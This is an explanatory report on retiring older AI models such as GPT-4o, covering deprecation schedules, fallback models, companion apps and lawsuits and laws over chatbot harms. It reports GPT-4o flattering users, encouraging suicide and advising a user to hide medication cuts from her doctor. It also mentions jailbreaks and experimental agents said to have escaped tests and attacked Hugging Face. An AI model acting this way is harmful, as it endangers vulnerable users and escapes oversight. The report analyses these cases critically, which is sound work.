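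Anthropic's findings suggest that this is a real drawback. When it released Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said the model was less sycophantic and less likely to encourage delusional thinking than earlier Claude models. People who accepted the offer to continue with Sonnet 4 probably lost some of that improvement. In Anthropic's later tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of conversations with a lapse was nearly four times as high for Opus 4.8, the fallback model, as for Fable 5.

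In Anthropic's apps, the conversation also stays with the older model after the flagged message until the user switches it back, so someone diverted over a question about poison could go on to discuss their fears with Opus 4.8. Such cases should have become rarer in August 2026, when Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier to let through more everyday health questions. In Anthropic's tests, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. From then on, the remaining fallbacks went to Opus 5, which had done better than Opus 4.8 in the self-harm tests.

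Much other misuse also requires little expertise. An old model can write a threatening message or a convincing fraudulent email about as well as most criminals need. Companies had concentrated their defences on biological misuse, and the UK AI Security Institute found that jailbreaks were often much easier to find for other harmful requests. Developers who judge old models mainly on weapons knowledge may therefore leave them poorly protected against misuse for crimes that the models can already assist.

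A small new model might be a better fallback than a large old one. It could combine limited knowledge of weapons with the latest training in how to respond to people in distress. But it would still need strong defences, since the NBC News jailbreak worked about half the time on GPT-5-mini, which was both small and new.

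## How long do old snapshots and fine-tuned copies stay in use?

OpenAI has kept its main text models in the API for between 16 months and more than three years. GPT-4o's last text snapshots there will shut down on 14 January 2027, eleven months after the model left ChatGPT. Some fine-tuned copies of older models lasted two years longer than the models they came from. Customers may also be able to pay OpenAI to keep a model running after its official end.

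### GPT-4o in the API after February 2026

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, developers could still use the text model through the alias chatgpt-4o-latest and three dated snapshots. The alias stopped working four days later. The table shows what happened to the snapshots and, for comparison, to three other models. It gives each model's time in service from the date in its name, to the nearest month.

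| Model | OpenAI gave notice | Shutdown | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 29 months |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 26 months |
| gpt-4-0613 (June 2023) | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months |
| o3-2025-04-16 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
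| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |

The October shutdowns went ahead on schedule, according to Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026). In mid-November, OpenAI still gave 14 January as the shutdown date for the two remaining GPT-4o snapshots, and Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) repeated that date on 4 December.

OpenAI is retiring models faster than it used to. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 ran for three years and four months, and the first GPT-4o snapshot ran for two years and five months. The first GPT-5 will have run for sixteen months. When models are retired sooner, attackers have less time to find and share ways around a snapshot's refusals, and OpenAI has fewer old models to protect at once.

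Losing chatgpt-4o-latest probably mattered more to people attached to GPT-4o than the later shutdowns did, because this alias was updated to match the version in ChatGPT. The three snapshots were from 2024, so they lacked the early 2025 updates that shaped the model OpenAI restored that August. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user argued that "similar model ≠ same entity" and that their companion, "Fénylépő", existed only under that alias.

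OpenAI had told developers in November 2025 that it would shut down the alias, when the model was getting relatively little API use, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. A spokesperson said at the time that OpenAI had no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but the company announced one about two months later.

### How much notice does OpenAI give?

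OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model. For specialised variants, such as the chat and Codex versions, it promises three months, and by November 2026 it had added image generators to that group. It can shut down preview models with about two weeks' notice. It can shorten all these periods if "safety or compliance concerns" require it. In August 2026 OpenAI also promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but it had removed that sentence from the policy by mid-November.

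OpenAI gave six months' notice for the first GPT-4o snapshot but 92 days for the other two, although they are neither previews nor any of the variants it gives as examples of models with shorter notice. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out that this was half the promised minimum and that OpenAI's entry gave no reason. A complaint listed in the index of the OpenAI Developer Forum, posted at the end of October, said the shutdown came "without required notice". In August OpenAI had announced the end of several transcription models in its *Changelog* for developers, but it made no entry there for the GPT-4o shutdown.

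The short notice is weak evidence that OpenAI considered GPT-4o unsafe, even though the policy makes exceptions only for safety and compliance. The same notice covered GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini under the heading "GPT-4 series model deprecations", which suggests that OpenAI was retiring a whole generation. Two weeks earlier, it had given only 97 days' notice for its text-to-speech models, which nobody had accused of encouraging delusions. Three months was also a long time to keep GPT-4o running if OpenAI thought it too dangerous to keep for six.

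Cost may be a better explanation. OpenAI may have thought that customers needed less time to accept a newer, much cheaper model. It named GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models three weeks after releasing it. Luna costs $0.10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $0.50 per million of output. In late 2025, GPT-4o cost $2.50 for input and $10 for output, which is 25 and 20 times as much. Customers will save less than those prices imply, though, because Luna reasons before answering by default and so produces more text.

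On 1 October OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex six months' notice when its rule required only three, so it wasn't shortening every deadline that month. It seems to have chosen a shorter period for the GPT-4 series, and either used its safety and compliance exception without announcing it or broke its own rule. It may have explained the decision in emails to customers. Without a public reason, a firm that runs a companion app on GPT-4o can't tell whether to switch by January or stop using the model at once.

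### Fine-tuned copies

A fine-tuned copy now shuts down on the same day as its base model. But in November 2023, when OpenAI announced the end of gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, it said that fine-tuned models created from it were "not affected", though customers could no longer make new ones.

The base model shut down in September 2024. A developer's table in *Deprecation notice*, a forum thread about the 2026 shutdowns, lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the model's fine-tuned copies. A firm that fine-tuned the model in 2023 could therefore keep using its copy for more than two years after the base model shut down. For two other models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, the fine-tuned copies outlasted the originals by only 25 days.

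Fine-tuned copies are harder to check than ordinary snapshots. Outside researchers could test GPT-4o in 2026 because anyone with an API account could request it, but only the organisation that made a fine-tuned copy can request it. If fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals, that organisation's staff or customers would be the most likely to notice.

OpenAI's instructions about how long fine-tuned copies would keep working were confusing. In October 2026, the page announcing that six groups of fine-tuned models would shut down that month still carried OpenAI's old promise that fine-tuned models were "not affected". Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) warned that someone looking for reassurance would find the wrong sentence. In a newer sentence, OpenAI promised that fine-tuned models would work until it "deprecated" their base model. OpenAI then defined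 deprecation as starting with the announcement, so the copies should have stopped working in April. It evidently meant the shutdown date. By November, OpenAI had added a clearer rule that the copies follow the same shutdown schedule as their base models, but it had left the ambiguous sentence in place.

OpenAI is also phasing out the creation of new fine-tuned copies. In May 2026 it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose access on 6 January 2027. The forum table lists only four surviving models as open to fine-tuning, and all four shut down on 14 January. If the table is complete, a copy made on the last permitted day will run for about a week.

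Most owners of a fine-tuned GPT-4o will have to replace it with a newer model and a carefully written prompt, or leave OpenAI. That should improve safety for those who stay, since the newer model has had better safety training. One developer in the forum thread said they would rather move to Mistral, a Chinese model or an open-source one than fine-tune with OpenAI again. When a firm downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, no outside company checks its traffic.

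### What a shutdown date does not cover

A shutdown ends a model's standard API access, but OpenAI says in some cases developers may be able to "provision dedicated capacity for continued access" afterwards. They would rent computing power reserved for them and run the old model on it. OpenAI asks anyone interested to contact its sales team, and doesn't publish which models or customers are included or how long the access lasts. GPT-4o may therefore still be used in customer-facing products after 14 January 2027, and outsiders would have no easy way to find out.

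By November 2026 OpenAI had also dropped its definition of "legacy" API models as those that no longer receive updates. It now calls a model active, deprecated or shut down. A model can be years old and still count as active, so developers can learn from the new labels how long they can use it, but not whether anyone is maintaining its safeguards.

Other companies' products drop OpenAI's models on their own schedules. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave 1 June 2026 as the model's last day in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, seven months before the API shutdown. OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from the API first, in July 2025. VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* reported that OpenAI had no plans at the time to remove the model from ChatGPT, where it stayed until 2026.

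Microsoft runs its own copies of OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud and sets its own retirement dates. Customers on standard deployments could use the May and August 2024 snapshots until 31 March 2026, according to Microsoft. Those on other plans, including customers who reserve capacity in advance, had until 1 October. Both dates were earlier than OpenAI's.

Microsoft planned to start upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments automatically on 9 March, whereas requests to a model that OpenAI has shut down fail. An automatic upgrade moves neglected software to a safer model, but it may change a product that nobody has tested with that model. Microsoft also gives fine-tuned models a different schedule from their base models, so on Azure a fine-tuned copy can still be in use after the original is retired.

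Anthropic's recent models have stayed in use for about as long as the first GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and Digital Matters listed it for retirement in January 2027, about fourteen months later. Google Cloud kept each of its two 2024 snapshots of Gemini 1.5 Pro available for about a year. The first GPT-4o snapshot stayed in use for 29 months, which is unusually long by comparison.

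### Errors in the shutdown lists

Developers have found several mistakes in OpenAI's announcements. In August 2026, OpenAI's list recorded gpt-4-1106-preview as shut down on 26 March 2026 but also scheduled its shutdown for 23 October. A developer had reported in April that the model no longer worked. OpenAI's email in April also included a model for searching text that the company wasn't retiring. In July it announced the end of "gpt-4o-audio", but a reply in *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist* said that no working model had ever had that name.

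A mistake about a speech model is more worrying because it went in the other direction. In August, OpenAI listed gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20 as having shut down on 23 July 2026. By November, OpenAI listed it as deprecated, with a shutdown date of 6 January 2027. Either OpenAI had brought the model back, perhaps because users complained that its successor didn't work properly, or it had never switched the model off.

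None of these errors caused any known harm, but they mean that a customer, researcher or regulator can't rely on the list alone to establish which old models are running. Anyone checking those models' safeguards has to establish that first.

### Safeguards have shutdown dates too

OpenAI shut down its older text-moderation filters on 27 October 2025, after six months' notice. All three model names stopped working, including text-moderation-latest, which a developer might reasonably have expected to redirect to the replacement, omni-moderation. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 ran for almost a year longer.

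If a developer missed the announcement, the effect on their product depends on how they programmed it to handle errors. Suppose a chatbot sends every message to text-moderation-latest before passing it to GPT-4o. After 27 October 2025 the filter returns an error. If the developer programmed the chatbot to stop whenever the filter fails, it stops working, and somebody complains and gets it fixed. But if the developer let it continue so that brief faults in the filter wouldn't interrupt the service, every message now reaches GPT-4o unchecked, and users see no difference.

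OpenAI was also closing Evals, a platform that developers could have used to test replacements for GPT-4o. It made existing tests read-only on 31 October 2026 and scheduled the platform to close on 30 November, halfway through GPT-4o's notice period. During the same months, it was advising customers to compare the old and new models' answers to representative requests. Developers could move their tests to another tool, Promptfoo, but a small firm then had to move its tests and replace GPT-4o before January.

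### Who still uses the old models?

GPT-4o remained common in business software after it had almost disappeared from ChatGPT. *State of AI Engineering*, a report by the software-monitoring company Datadog, used records from more than a thousand of Datadog's customers. In March 2026, 22% of them used GPT-4o, about as many as used the much newer GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Datadog also reported that GPT-4o was the most common model in the requests it examined. In January 2026, OpenAI had justified retiring the model from ChatGPT by saying that only 0.1% of users chose it each day.

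OpenAI measured the share of people who picked GPT-4o from a menu, while Datadog measured the share of organisations whose software called it. An organisation that sent a handful of test requests counts the same in Datadog's 22% as one that sent millions. Datadog also warns that its customers are more serious about software performance, and more likely to use cloud services, than companies in general. A firm that pays to monitor its AI requests is probably better than average at replacing old models, so the share elsewhere could be higher.

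Much of this use may carry little risk. An old model that sorts invoices doesn't need a safety router, and it can't do much harm by being too agreeable. Datadog doesn't separate that kind of work from conversations with the public. It did find that system prompts, which hold developers' instructions, made up 69% of the text its customers sent to models, and it says some of those instructions were safety rules.

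Firms keep old models mainly because replacing them takes work. Datadog found that customers added new models quickly but were slow to remove old ones. More than 70% used at least three models, and the share using more than six had nearly doubled in a year. OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection, told Datadog that about the same proportion of teams used three or more. That figure doesn't show how old the models were, but marketplaces make it easier to add a new model without giving up an old one.

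*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, also found that OpenAI's older models still saw a lot of use. Among business customers, 46% of OpenAI's were using GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro, while 75% of Anthropic's were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5. Firms often kept the older OpenAI models because they had adopted them early and the models continued to "work well enough". A firm can see that its old model still does the job, but it is less likely to notice that the model's successor handles a suicidal customer better.

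Some owners may not know they are using an old model. Digital Matters told website owners to check any AI feature, chatbot or automated task they had set up in 2024 or 2025 and not touched since. Plugins often store the model's name in a database, where a search of the website's code won't find it. Many also request a short name such as "gpt-4o-mini", which doesn't appear in OpenAI's table of affected snapshots. Nobody has published a count of these forgotten installations, but many owners will probably discover theirs when the feature stops working in January.

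### Apps that sold GPT-4o to people who missed it

A few developers built chat apps for people who had lost GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Willison had suggested in August 2025, while the model was briefly gone, that a small but determined group of users might look for it elsewhere. *Lazarus AI Chat* (2026), a listing on Product Hunt, a website where developers announce new products, advertised "GPT-4o resurrected" three days before the February retirement. Another app, gpt4oll, offered "direct GPT-4o access through the official API", along with web search, file uploads and saved conversations.

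These apps could restore GPT-4o but not the protections OpenAI had built around it in ChatGPT: the safety router, age prediction, parental controls, break reminders and the system prompt. In the statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Turley described the router as a system "in ChatGPT", so GPT-4o itself would normally answer when someone in distress wrote to it through an outside app.

An app's developer could build substitutes for all of these. Neither advertisement mentions any, though the apps may have unadvertised safeguards. Such safeguards could matter a lot, since Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-4o considerably more harmful through the bare API than in ChatGPT.

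Lazarus also offered GPT-4o on a free tier that required no credit card, whereas ChatGPT had kept the model behind a paywall since August 2025. It promised unlimited memory and let people import their whole ChatGPT history. Someone who had spent months developing a delusion with GPT-4o could have imported those conversations, which was risky because GPT-4o tended to accept delusions more readily as the history grew.

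The number of people affected was probably small. Lazarus had three followers on Product Hunt, and neither app's advertising gives a user count. But people who follow GPT-4o to an unknown app are likely to be among those most attached to it. Any app that relies on OpenAI's standard API will have to close or switch to another model under the same name by 14 January 2027, and its users may get less warning than OpenAI gave developers.

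## What do courts and regulators expect of a company that keeps an old model running?

Neither courts nor regulators have set a clear standard yet. Families have sued OpenAI over GPT-4o, but most of the best-known suits are about how the company first released the model, not its decision to keep offering it. AI safety laws in the European Union, California and New York mostly impose duties when a company releases or changes a model, and impose far fewer when it keeps selling a model unchanged.

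### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The families' accounts are allegations that no court is known to have tested at trial.

| Suit | Filed | Alleged harm | Main accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | 26 August 2025 | Death of a 16-year-old in April 2025 | Dangerous design, no adequate warning |
| Seven suits filed together | 6 November 2025 | Four suicides and serious harm to three other people | Premature release in 2024 |
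| Gray | January 2026 | Death of Austin Gordon, 40, in autumn 2025 | Reckless release, no warning |
| Wan | 27 October 2026 | Death of Bowen Wan, 31, in February 2026 | Dangerous medical advice, growth put before safeguards |

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the death of their son Adam. According to Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, they allege that GPT-4o made Adam dependent on it, endorsed his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released its most flattering update, so the suit concerns GPT-4o as it was before that update.

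OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Dataconomy reported that when the family amended its complaint, OpenAI listed its protections for users, including "rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models". This statement helps OpenAI show that it was acting on the problem, but it could also hurt the company in later cases, because people could still choose the model that OpenAI was routing those conversations away from.

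In November 2025, two legal groups, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed the seven suits on behalf of six adults and one teenager. The groups accuse OpenAI of knowingly releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

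One of the seven plaintiffs, Jacob Irwin, came to believe he had found a theory that allowed faster-than-light travel, and he spent 63 days in psychiatric facilities. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), his lawyers blame a decision to "curtail safety testing" and rush the product to market. If a court accepts that argument, companies would learn a lot about how they should launch models but little about how they should maintain old ones.

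On 3 February 2026, California's courts coordinated at least one of the seven suits with similar cases in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law. Coordination lets one judge handle the questions the cases share. At the end of May, Edelson PC wrote that courts were still working through the threshold legal questions in suits against AI companies. By October, OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

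### Does the Gordon case turn on the reinstatement?

The legal claims reported so far don't depend on OpenAI's reinstatement of GPT-4o, although the headline of Futurism's *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o* (2026) suggests that they do. The reinstatement is still an important part of the story.

Gordon had used ChatGPT for years and had grown close to GPT-4o, which he called Juniper. He disliked GPT-5 and was relieved when GPT-4o came back. On 12 August 2025 GPT-4o told him that it had "felt the break" between them and that GPT-5 didn't love him the way it did. In October, according to the suit, it helped him turn a favourite children's book into a "suicide lullaby". Police found his body on 2 November.

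His mother, Stephanie Gray, accuses OpenAI of recklessly releasing a dangerous product and of failing to tell users how it had changed. Courthouse News' *Mother says ChatGPT used son’s favorite book to encourage his suicide* lists claims including manslaughter, wrongful death, encouragement of suicide, product liability and failure to warn. She wants punitive damages and a court order that would make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about suicide and alert users' emergency contacts. Neither report mentions a separate claim that restoring GPT-4o was unlawful.

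Her lawyers could still use the reinstatement to strengthen their existing claims. Gordon's last long conversation took place entirely after OpenAI had withdrawn the model and chosen to bring it back. He began it on 8 October, five days after OpenAI switched its safety router to the retrained GPT-5 Instant. Futurism read all 289 pages and found that ChatGPT mentioned a suicide hotline only once. Either the router missed most of the danger or the newer model also responded badly. A router failure seems more likely, since much of the conversation was about a picture book and "quiet in the house", which a detector could easily mistake for a discussion of literature.

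### A death on the day before GPT-4o's retirement

The Wan case is a clearer test of what it means to keep an old model running. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that Bowen Wan was taking 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day for epilepsy. Amazon was eliminating her job, and she worried that the drug was affecting her speech when she needed to do well in interviews. Her parents allege that on 16 January 2026 GPT-4o began a plan to take her off the drug entirely in about 25 days.

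OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January. Wan had a doctor's appointment the same day, and ChatGPT had allegedly advised her not to mention that she was reducing her dose. She died on or about 12 February, a day before OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

OpenAI may argue that the schedule itself was not reckless, because the drug's US label calls for reducing the dose over at least two weeks. The other allegations are harder to answer. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports that ChatGPT allegedly sped up the reductions and described her seizures and other symptoms as part of recovery. According to chat logs, she raised concerns about the reductions at least 158 times, and ChatGPT only occasionally told her to talk to her doctors. Her parents also claim that ChatGPT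 practised medicine unlawfully.

An OpenAI spokesman replied that Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. That is reassuring about future users, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI still offered the model in January 2026, five months after GPT-5 came out. Her parents reportedly accuse OpenAI of putting growth before safeguards and want a court to order changes to how ChatGPT gives medical advice, but their reported claims don't focus on the decision to keep the older model available.

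### Design defects and warnings

*Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint* brings the Raines' main claims, design defect and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. Under strict liability, a company can be liable for its product even if it was careful, whereas negligence depends on whether the company did what a reasonable company would have done.

A product has a *design defect* if it is dangerous even when the company makes it exactly as planned. California courts use two tests. The first is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary user would expect. The second is whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. The families argue that GPT-4o was dangerous because OpenAI designed it to be agreeable and intimate.

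*Failure to warn* means that the company didn't tell users about a danger it knew of or should have known of. A general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes may not be enough if the danger is that it will agree with a user's delusion. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) calls the use of such theories against AI companies novel. Courts may first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, but that decision doesn't bind California's courts.

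A later suit, filed for a man who survived a suicide attempt, adds a claim that could matter for partly protected models. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges *negligent undertaking*, a doctrine under which somebody who takes on the job of protecting others can be liable for doing it carelessly. A plaintiff might argue that OpenAI took on such a job when it promised to route sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o. The drawback is that a company could then face more liability for an imperfect router than for having none.

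### What knowledge adds once a safer model exists

By August 2025 OpenAI could hardly claim, as it could have in May 2024, that it hadn't foreseen what GPT-4o would do to some users. It had withdrawn the flattering update and admitted that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion. That knowledge matters most for negligence, because a reasonable company takes more care once it knows of a danger. It also affects punitive damages, which California allows when clear and convincing evidence shows that a company consciously disregarded people's safety.

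In another case, a woman is suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company replied that it wasn't liable because it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The same reply would be weaker in a case about an old model, because the plaintiff wouldn't need to show that OpenAI knew about a particular person, only that it knew how the model tended to treat similar people.

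California law also recognises a claim for negligent failure to recall or retrofit, meaning to repair a product after selling it. The plaintiff must show that the company learned of the danger and that a reasonable manufacturer would have acted. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that a repair was impractical. It runs GPT-4o on computers it controls and could have added a safeguard for every ChatGPT user within hours, whereas a carmaker has to find thousands of owners and persuade them to visit a garage.

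OpenAI would have better arguments on other points. It added a router, break reminders and a paywall, which a jury might consider reasonable precautions. Many adults had asked for the old model and said it helped them. The families also have to prove that the choice of model made a difference, since a person in crisis might also have come to harm while talking to GPT-5.

The strength of that last argument depends on the date. The day after the Raine suit was filed, Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4o in sycophancy and emotional reliance. Plaintiffs can quote this as an admission that a safer alternative existed, but it is uncertain whether the August version of GPT-5 was any safer for people in distress. The claim that OpenAI had a safer model ready is much stronger from 3 October 2025, when it released the retrained version. Gordon's last long conversation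 and Wan's reductions both began after that date.

### Can a safer successor prove that the old model was defective?

A later safety improvement does not by itself prove that a company was at fault for an older product. If a carmaker introduces better brakes in 2026, someone who crashed an older car in 2025 can't win a lawsuit just by pointing to the new brakes, because the improvement may have been impossible or unknown when the company built the older car. Companies would also have a reason to delay safety improvements if courts treated every one as an admission of fault.

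In US federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, but the court may allow it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was possible if the company disputes that. California has a similar rule for negligence, but its Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the rule doesn't apply to strict liability. The Raines, who sued in a California court, may therefore be able to use GPT-5 as evidence for some of their claims but not for others.

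These rules cover only measures that a company takes after the injury. GPT-5, the safety router and the October retraining all came after Adam Raine's death but before Gordon's and Wan's, so in the two later cases they are part of what OpenAI knew and could do at the time. In the carmaker example, the company would now be offering the old brakes alongside the new ones, and a customer who crashed in 2027 could reasonably ask why the old ones were still available.

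The customer would still have to show that the old brakes were unreasonably dangerous. A newer model is nearly always better at something, so a company that had to withdraw each model as soon as it had a better one could never offer businesses a stable snapshot. The families' case depends on how large and serious the difference between the old and new models was, and on whether OpenAI told users about it.

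### What the states have asked for

State governments have said a lot about sycophantic chatbots but almost nothing about older models. In December 2025, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025) describes the letter as demanding more quality control and other safeguards. The attorneys general reportedly also asked for recall procedures, safety tests and warnings to users.

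A recall procedure for old models could be very useful if it set out in advance what evidence would lead a company to withdraw a model and who would decide. OpenAI had no published rule of that kind when it restored GPT-4o. But a letter has no legal force, and the idea doesn't seem to have been taken up in the lawsuits that followed.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accused the company of releasing ChatGPT knowing it was harmful, and brought claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The complaint uses the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 as evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable, and cites OpenAI's own statement about it, as PPC Land reported. Later that month, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI,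 Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026).

On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. These are the failings most associated with GPT-4o, but Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes the suits as about ChatGPT in general. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT as it now operates, which would do little for someone using GPT-4o through another company's app. OpenAI pointed in response to parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers.

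California's suit of 16 November concerns experimental AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The suit has even less to do with old models, but its accusation that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices could apply to an old model too, if a company advertised safeguards that the model didn't have.

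### Does any rule apply because a model is still on offer?

Some do, but the main AI safety laws demand most from a company when it releases or changes a model.

| Rule | When the main safety report is due | What continues for an unchanged older model |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | At release, with regular updates for a company's most capable models | Monitoring, reports of serious incidents, and an update if new evidence undermines the original assessment |
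| California's SB 53 | At the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The company's own published safety framework, and reports of critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents |
| California's SB 243 | No report at release | A procedure for conversations about suicide, for as long as the chatbot is offered |

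The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way to meet them, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. A signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. If the model is among its most capable, the signatory must update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed.

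An older model usually drops out of the six-monthly cycle when its successors arrive. The company must still update its report if it has reason to think its original justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or an advance in testing methods. A major change in how people use the model can also be a reason to update. Anthropic arguably made such a change when it chose the older Opus 4.8 to answer requests too risky for Fable 5.

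This arrangement is sensible if companies look for new evidence about their old models. If nobody tries new jailbreaks on an old model, the company may never learn anything that would require an update. The Code also focuses on large-scale dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Companies must report serious incidents involving a death or grave harm to someone's mental health, but it isn't clear that a model encouraging individual users' delusions counts as a systemic risk.

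The AI Act gives companies until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. GPT-4o is one of these models, and its last standard snapshots should be gone by then. GPT-5 came out five days after the cut-off, so it doesn't get the extra time. The European Commission can now order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a covered model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for GPT-4o, but outside estimates are below that threshold. The law requires a transparency report before a company deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A reinstatement like GPT-4o's, which put the same weights back into service after a few days, doesn't obviously count as either, so it probably wouldn't require a report.

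California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which could protect older frontier models if the framework includes them. However, the law is about catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a series of separate suicides would not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's approach closely but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

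SB 243, a less prominent law also in force in California since January 2026, fits GPT-4o best. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must have a procedure to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. The law applies whatever the model's age, and people harmed by a violation can sue. If a small firm sells a companion app built on GPT-4o, that firm has these duties. But a procedure is a modest requirement, and the law doesn't make anyone test how the old model behaves after a hundred messages.

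The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closest to requiring upkeep. It treats software as a product and recognises medically confirmed psychological harm. A better successor doesn't by itself make the older product defective, but a company can be liable if it fails to provide safety updates within its control. The directive covers only products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so it will help users of models that become old in 2028 more than people still using GPT-4o.

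## Should older models be kept, updated or withdrawn?

Whether to keep, update or withdraw an older model depends mostly on who is using it and for what. A firm that sorts invoices with a two-year-old snapshot can reasonably keep it until a replacement has passed its tests. GPT-4o is much harder to justify in an app where people talk about their lives, because it encouraged delusions far more often than its later successors do. For a model like that, it is probably best to withdraw it from general use with several months' notice, store the weights and let researchers apply for access. Many of GPT-4o's users disagree, and some of their arguments are good.

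### What the #keep4o campaign wants

The campaign takes its name from a hashtag that spread on X when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that used it between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Even a perfect imitation by a newer model might not have replaced Rui for that user.

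Lai also used word lists to find posts that complained of losing a choice and posts that made claims about users' rights. Rights claims appeared in 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, compared with 15% of the rest. They appeared in 52% of the posts with the most forceful wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", but there were only 31 such posts. Expressions of grief weren't clearly more common in posts about lost choice. Lai concludes that taking away the choice helped turn private complaints into a campaign about rights.

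That is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Complaining about a lost choice and demanding the right to choose are nearly the same, so some overlap was likely whatever the cause. The posts also came from only 381 accounts over nine days, and people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag.

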